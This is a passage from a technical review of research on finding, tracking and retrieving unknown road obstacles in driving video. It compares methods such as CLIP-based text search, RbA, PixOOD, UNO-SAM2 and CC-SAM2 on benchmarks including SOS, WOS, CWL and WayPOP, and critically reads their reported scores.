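In a paper at the computer vision conference WACV in 2024, Shoeb and colleagues replaced clustering with text search. A user types "dog" and gets back the video sequences that seem to contain one. The researchers argue that clustering by appearance separates members of the same category that look different, as happened with the three dogs, and that someone still has to supply an example image or label the clusters by hand.

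Their system first looks for unknown objects in each frame using Mask2Former, a newer segmentation network, and a score called RbA ("rejected by all"), which is high for pixels that don't fit any known class. It then removes some detections using a false-alarm filter and a predicted road area. A lightweight tracker similar to the 2022 one links the remaining detections across frames, and the system again drops tracks shorter than ten frames.

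What remains is a database of tracks, each a series of crops showing one object. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, converts both crops and text into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture of a dog should land near the word "dog". For a crop vector *g* and a query vector *f*, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(g,f) = \frac{g^{\top} f}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}$$

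The system returns a whole track if at least one of its crops reaches a chosen similarity threshold. A dog 30 metres away may be unrecognisable, but if the tracker has linked that view to a clear one from a few metres away, the search returns both. The system needs to convert the crops only once, so it can run a new query without processing the video again.

The rule has a drawback that Shoeb and colleagues do not discuss. A single accidental match returns an entire track, and the longer a false alarm lasts, the more likely such a match becomes.

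They tested the system on SOS, CWL and the newly labelled WOS, using the names of the object classes as queries. A retrieved crop counts as correct if most pixels in its rectangle belong to the requested class. Taken literally, this rule would count a perfect crop of a crutch lying diagonally as wrong, since most of the rectangle would be road. The retrieval score is again an AuPRC, here computed over all similarity thresholds.

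Shoeb and colleagues compared searches on full images, on crops without tracking, and on crops with tracking. Cropping helped a great deal because an obstacle fills so little of a street scene, and tracking improved the results further. However, they show the results only as curves, without figures for the gain, and they assumed that every object had been detected and tracked correctly. The experiment therefore supports linking near and distant views, but it does not measure how much of the benefit remains when a real tracker loses an object halfway.

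The results with real detections vary widely:

| Retrieval AuPRC (%) | SOS | WOS | CWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based detector, as in 2022 | 37.53 | 26.03 | 26.33 |
| RbA detector | 52.44 | 58.83 | 37.48 |
| RbA, without the false-alarm filter | 24.29 | 32.55 | 35.95 |
| RbA, with the true road area | 65.01 | 64.59 | 40.87 |
| Perfect detection and tracking | 81.85 | 75.56 | 75.81 |

The last row shows how well CLIP matches words to crops when detection and tracking make no errors. Errors in those two steps lower the score by another 29 points on SOS and 38 on CWL. Shoeb and colleagues found that their tracker was almost perfect when they gave it correct detections, so the detector is the main weakness.

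The main detection error seems to differ between datasets. On SOS, removing the false-alarm filter halves the score, and supplying the true road area adds almost 13 points, so false alarms account for much of the error. Neither change has much effect on CWL, where missed objects are the more likely problem, and a tracker cannot link views of an object that the detector never found.

Shoeb and colleagues also report a strong correlation between retrieval and the detector's mean F1. Within each dataset, the detector with the higher F1 does retrieve better, but there are only two detectors to compare. The pattern does not hold across datasets, since RbA has both its highest F1 and its lowest retrieval score on CWL.

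Clustering remains useful alongside text search because it can turn up objects that nobody thought to search for. Text search needs a query, so it suits an investigator who already knows, for example, that the car hit a dog. The published scores do not show which method works better, because the two papers measure different things.

### Larger haystacks

Every video in the three datasets contains an obstacle, so these retrieval scores mostly measure how well a method sorts unknown objects, not how well it finds one in hours of ordinary traffic. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that kind of search. It combines 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets, with human labels for 90 rare classes, including wheelbarrows, shopping carts and animals. Some classes appear in fewer than 50 images.

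The best ready-made model for text search reached a mean average precision of only 14.27%. This gives some idea of how much harder the search becomes at scale, although the figure is not comparable with the AuPRC of 52.44% on SOS because the images, classes and scoring all differ. OpenCLIP, an open version of the model family that Shoeb and colleagues used, scored 7.45%, so their choice of encoder now looks dated. The best model compares the query with small patches of the image, which fits their finding that searching whole scenes works badly for small objects. Text queries also worked better than example images, which reached 8.31% at best.

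The latest papers on searching driving video include *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026) and *TraVEL* (2026). The retrieved data can also be used to retrain a network, but *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes research on continuous learning from such data as "still in its infancy". SearchAD ranks single images, so it does not show whether tracking would help to find rare objects in a collection of that size.

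## Have later methods done better, and does using video help?

The BMVC workshop in Glasgow on 27 November 2024 included a 45-minute challenge session titled "OOD tracking on videos". The challenge page lists no scores, but much of the later evidence seems to stem from the challenge. Varghese and colleagues link to that page as the source of the SOS and WOS videos, and people behind several of the methods they compare took part in the workshop. Jiri Matas, a co-author of PixOOD and DaCUP, gave the first talk, and Siniša Šegvić, a co-author of the detector in UNO-SAM2, was an organiser.

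Varghese and colleagues published their comparison in September 2026. AuPRC and mean F1 are percentages.

| | SOS AuPRC | SOS mean F1 | SOS MOTA | WOS AuPRC | WOS mean F1 | WOS MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 baseline | 85.20 | 50.40 | 0.32 | 94.92 | 30.13 | 0.13 |
| PixOOD | 94.76 | 47.15 | 0.41 | 97.57 | 43.36 | 0.00 |
| DaCUP | 93.57 | 20.25 | −1.34 | 83.13 | 12.93 | −2.26 |
| UNO-SAM2 | 90.21 | 15.45 | 0.44 | 88.10 | 26.57 | 0.37 |
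| RbA | 89.47 | 53.58 | 0.36 | 93.76 | 48.52 | 0.23 |
| Varghese and colleagues | 93.34 | 33.65 | −0.032 | 74.27 | 15.13 | −0.029 |

PixOOD checks how well each patch of the image fits the known classes, without training on any unknown objects. DaCUP learns what normal road looks like and flags whatever it cannot reconstruct. UNO-SAM2 passes the segments from a single-image detector to SAM 2, which tracks them through the video.

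Progress looks modest when measured by MOTA. The best score rises from 0.32 to 0.41 on SOS and from 0.13 to 0.23 on WOS, excluding UNO-SAM2, which needs future frames. The method that reaches 0.41 on SOS, PixOOD, scores 0.00 on WOS.

The baseline row probably understates the progress, though. Its SOS scores almost match those that Maag and colleagues got when they trained the false-alarm filter on SOS itself. With the filter trained on CWL instead, they got a MOTA of −0.08. PixOOD needs no labelled obstacles for training, so it may be fairer to compare its MOTA of 0.41 with −0.08, provided nobody tuned its threshold on SOS.

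Small gaps in the table mean little. On SOS, PixOOD and UNO-SAM2 differ by about 45 errors in roughly 1,500 object appearances. Flagging a single stain in every labelled frame of one average clip would add 56 errors, which is more than that difference.

### What the RbA result measures

RbA is an anomaly score for single images that Nayal and colleagues published in 2023. Varghese and colleagues mistakenly call it a "retrieval-based approach" and credit it to Shoeb and colleagues, whose retrieval paper used RbA and is the source of the scores. Like the baseline's detector, the network behind RbA was trained on COCO objects as stand-ins for unknown ones. The retrieval paper's text search runs after detection and tracking, so it cannot affect the tracking score. The RbA row therefore tests the same kind of system as the 2022 baseline, with a newer detector.

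In experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, removing false alarms matters far more than the choice between the old detector and RbA. Switching to RbA raises MOTA on SOS only from 0.32 to 0.36. Removing the false-alarm filter lowers it to −1.57, and supplying the true road area raises it to 0.68, higher than any score in the table. On WOS, the full system scores 0.23, compared with −0.99 without the filter and 0.46 with the true road area.

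### A detector that needs no extra training

Varghese and colleagues' own method looks for the road and treats whatever the model does not recognise as road as a possible obstacle. It uses two ready-made models without further training:

1. It prompts SAM 2 with three points near the bottom of the image, where the road should be, two points near the top, where it should not be, and a box around the lower 70%.
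2. SAM 2 proposes several outlines. The method takes the one SAM 2 rates highest among those that touch the bottom edge and cover more than 10% of the image.
3. SAM 2 also gives each pixel *i* a value ℓ, which is high where the pixel looks like road. The OOD score is
$$s_i = 1 - \sigma(\ell_i)$$
where σ converts the value to a number between 0 and 1. Neighbouring pixels in the road area that score above 0.5 form a segment.
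4. The method deletes segments smaller than 200 pixels, as well as those of at least 500 pixels that touch the bottom edge, which are usually the car's own bonnet.
5. A second model, Depth Anything V2, estimates relative depth from the single image. The method compares the median depth *d* inside a segment *C* with the median in a ring of road *R* around it:
$$\Delta = \left|\operatorname{median}_{C}\, d - \operatorname{median}_{R}\, d\right|$$
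If the difference is below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the segment counts as flat, like a manhole cover or a lane marking, and the method drops it.

A simple tracker then matches segments in consecutive frames by overlap.

Most of the pixel score comes from the box in step 1. On SOS, AuPRC is 7.05% with a single point, 18.89% with all five points and 93.34% once the box is added. Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that a differently mounted camera would need different prompts. They also compared the prompts on SOS and LostAndFound, two of the datasets they report results on, so the 93.34% probably somewhat overstates the method's performance.

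Steps 4 and 5 are needed to turn good pixel-level results into usable objects. Without them, mean F1 on SOS is only 2.93%, because specks and the bonnet outnumber the real obstacles. Deleting small segments raises it to 23.02%, and the depth check then raises it to 33.65%. On LostAndFound, the depth check adds less than one point. It could also delete a real object that lies flat. Varghese and colleagues consider flat objects less dangerous, which is reasonable for a spill but less so for a pallet.

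### Why good pixel scores do not ensure tracking

This method separates obstacle pixels from road on SOS better than the baseline does, with an AuPRC of 93.34%, but its MOTA is −0.032. DaCUP has a similar AuPRC and a MOTA of −1.34. JSR-Net, an older method related to DaCUP that Varghese and colleagues also list, has a higher AuPRC than the baseline, at 87.01%, but a MOTA of −4.59. Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between AuPRC and MOTA on SOS is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean that both metrics rank the methods in the same order.

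Varghese and colleagues blame the linking step for their low tracking scores, especially on WOS, where objects can move so far between frames that their outlines no longer overlap. Linking errors can only be part of the explanation, since MOTA cannot fall below zero without false alarms. The method's MOTP, the average distance between the centres of matched predicted and true objects, is 86 pixels on SOS and 408 on WOS, compared with 12 and 51 for the baseline. Because this distance is measured within a frame, the large values also suggest that many predicted segments are much too big or matched to the wrong object.

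Image benchmarks can hide small false alarms. In their 2025 review of OOD segmentation, Shoeb and colleagues criticise the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark for deleting predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels before it scores whole objects. That score therefore doesn't penalise a method for scattering small false alarms across the road, but a tracking test may count each one as an error in every frame.

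UNO-SAM2 shows the opposite pattern, with the lowest mean F1 on SOS in the table but the best MOTA on both datasets. Its matched centres are only 2 to 4 pixels from the true ones. Varghese and colleagues do not explain the mismatch between F1 and MOTA. Perhaps F1 was measured on the detector's raw segments and MOTA on the cleaner segments produced after SAM 2 tracked them.

They point out that UNO-SAM2 uses future frames as well as past ones. It could detect an obstacle 5 metres away and then trace it back to earlier frames where it was 18 metres away, which a car cannot do while driving. This is not a drawback for searching or labelling recordings. It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the future frames and how much from SAM 2's ability to follow an outline. SAM 2 can work from its memory of earlier frames alone, so running the same detector with a forward-only tracker would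 separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include such a run.

Even a method that uses only past frames may be too slow for a car. Shoeb and colleagues note in the review that RbA and the UNO detector use a network backbone with about 200 million parameters, which they call impractical for real-time use. Varghese and colleagues report no running times, and their method runs two large models on every frame.

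### Networks that process several frames at once

All the detectors so far look at one image at a time. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) argue that this wastes information, because an obstacle in one frame will probably still be there in the next. They compared nine single-image methods with several video models on SOS, LostAndFound, the Indian dataset LidarSOD and a new collection of longer videos.

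Their own video model, CC-SAM2, keeps SAM 2 unchanged and adds an output stage trained on known street classes. It treats a pixel as suspicious if no known class gets a high score there. The model takes two consecutive labelled frames as input.

To measure stability over time, they adapted a score called video consistency. Let *A* be the true obstacle pixels in a frame and *Â* the predicted ones. Over *T* frames,

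$$VC = \frac{|\hat{A}_1 \cap \dots \cap \hat{A}_T \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_T|}{|A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_T|}$$

This takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame and calculates the share that the method also flags in every frame. A method that flagged the whole road would score perfectly, so Rai and colleagues calculate the same share for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two, which they call VC*. Some of their SOS results, all in per cent:

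| | Input | AuPRC | FPR95 | F1 | VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Logit | single frame | 74.44 | 20.99 | 31.35 | 60.21 |
| Mask2Anomaly | single frame | 64.81 | 25.11 | 31.97 | 52.42 |
| RbA | single frame | 86.19 | 7.67 | 7.47 | 44.70 |
| Mask2Former-Video | video | 57.23 | 15.61 | 21.05 | 43.13 |
| CC-SAM2 | video | 79.24 | 3.69 | 28.14 | 43.27 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on SOS and the other three datasets. Rai and colleagues attribute this to its use of several frames, but CC-SAM2 also benefits from SAM 2's far larger training set. The single-image baseline from 2022 had an FPR95 of only 1.26% and an AuPRC of 85.56%. The comparison is rough because that baseline was trained on stand-ins for unknown objects, and Rai and colleagues left out SOS obstacles smaller than 225 pixels. Still, random guessing gets an AuPRC of about 0.9% in both evaluations, so both seem to cover the same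 road area.

On SOS, the video method CC-SAM2 scores 43.27% for consistency, below the 60.21% of Max Logit, a simple method that flags pixels where the network's highest raw class score is low. On LostAndFound and LidarSOD, CC-SAM2 leads by two to three points.

VC* is weak evidence for either conclusion. It does not use identifiers, so it cannot measure tracking, and it counts only places in the image that the obstacle covers in every frame. It also seems to depend heavily on the threshold. The Energy method has an AuPRC of 65.85% on SOS but a VC* of exactly zero, the same as random guessing. Max Softmax has almost the same AuPRC as Max Logit, but its VC* is only 13.32%. Differences this large probably come from where the threshold falls on each method's scale, which may also partly explain Max Logit's lead.

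Giving CC-SAM2 more frames made it worse overall. Its AuPRC on SOS fell from 65.29% with two input frames to 42.63% with four and 16.92% with eight. (The main results give 79.24% for two frames, and Rai and colleagues do not explain the difference.) FPR95 improved from 3.48% with two frames to 2.71% with four, but rose to 6.13% with eight.

Rai and colleagues suggest that two more frames do harm because the labelled SOS images are too far apart in time. There are only about three per second, so consecutive inputs have less in common than neighbouring frames of ordinary video. They expect longer inputs to help at a higher frame rate, but they did not test this. The SOS camera advances only an estimated 36 centimetres between labelled frames, so the gaps may not explain so much harm. They also report no results for CC-SAM2 with a single frame, which would most directly show whether its second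 frame helps.

Their case for longer videos rests on Apolloscape-Road-Obstacle, a set of 12,480 images in 12 sequences from China. The obstacles are traffic cones, road poles, tricycles and dustbins. CC-SAM2 has a VC* of 8.28% and an FPR95 of 3.90% there. The best results from the two single-image methods tested are 1.62% and 64.62% respectively. This is the best evidence so far for video models, but it has gaps. The results do not include Max Logit, the most consistent method on SOS. F1 is below 0.5% for every method. The videos also differ from SOS in much more than length, and it is not obvious how a model that takes two frames at a time would benefit much from a sequence of a thousand.

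### A larger test with inserted objects

In the 2025 review, Shoeb and colleagues call the existing benchmarks saturated and their street scenes too simple. They want new data that shows change over time, with unknown objects that move or are partly hidden. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of this by rendering 3D models into real recordings from Waymo's test cars. Each object stays in one place on the street while the car and traffic move past it.

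| | SOS | CWL | WayPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | real, no traffic | simulated, no traffic | real, with traffic |
| Unknown objects | real | simulated | rendered into the images |
| Different objects | 13 types | 18 types | about 670 models |
| Tracked objects | 26 | 62 | 980 |
| Labelled images | 1,129 | 1,210 | 21,300 |
| Cameras | 1 | 1 | 5 |

WayPOP has far more objects, but its 80 clips come from only 20 original drives. The objects include guitars, kegs, alligators and dragons. Some stand on pavements, so the benchmark covers unusual objects near the car as well as obstacles in its path. SOS has real objects with real shadows, which WayPOP only approximates.

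Mohan and colleagues tested how much realistic rendering matters. They measured panoptic quality, a score up to 100 that combines how many objects a method finds with how well it outlines them. As they improved the lighting, the colour matching and how other things hide the objects, RbA's score for unknown objects fell from 38.0 to 29.9 and Mask2Anomaly's from 38.4 to 24.3, while scores for known classes barely changed. Signs of crude editing had evidently been helping the detectors. Some of those signs may remain, so even the lower scores could overstate how well the detectors would do on real objects.

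Tracking is also much harder on WayPOP. Mohan and colleagues measure it by association quality (AQ), which penalises broken tracks more heavily than MOTA does. Suppose an object keeps the same size for 50 frames and the tracker outlines it perfectly but changes its identifier once, halfway through. MOTA is still 0.98, but AQ drops to 50 out of 100, because each identifier covers only half of the object's track.

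With the front camera alone, the best combination, the detector RbA with the tracker MASA, reaches an AQ of 22.9 for unknown objects. Trackers that compare appearance do better than one that relies mainly on motion, which reaches 16.6 with the same detector. This is consistent with the footage, in which an object's outlines in neighbouring frames typically overlap by only 15%.

Better detection alone would not solve this. When Mohan and colleagues supplied perfect outlines, the tracker DEVA reached an AQ of only 59.9, and SAM 3.1, a successor to SAM 2, reached 32.4. Shoeb and colleagues, however, had found that their light tracker was almost perfect on SOS, CWL and WOS when it received correct detections. The measures differ, but the older videos probably make linking detections across frames look easier than it is in traffic.

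Information from the video did help here. Since the inserted objects never move, Mohan and colleagues used the car's recorded motion to calculate where each one stood in the street, and rejoined tracks that ended and restarted at the same spot. With perfect outlines, this raised AQ from 59.9 to 68.4 for DEVA and from 32.4 to 60.0 for SAM 3.1. The correction works only for objects known to be stationary, so it would not help with the dogs and rolling balls in WOS.
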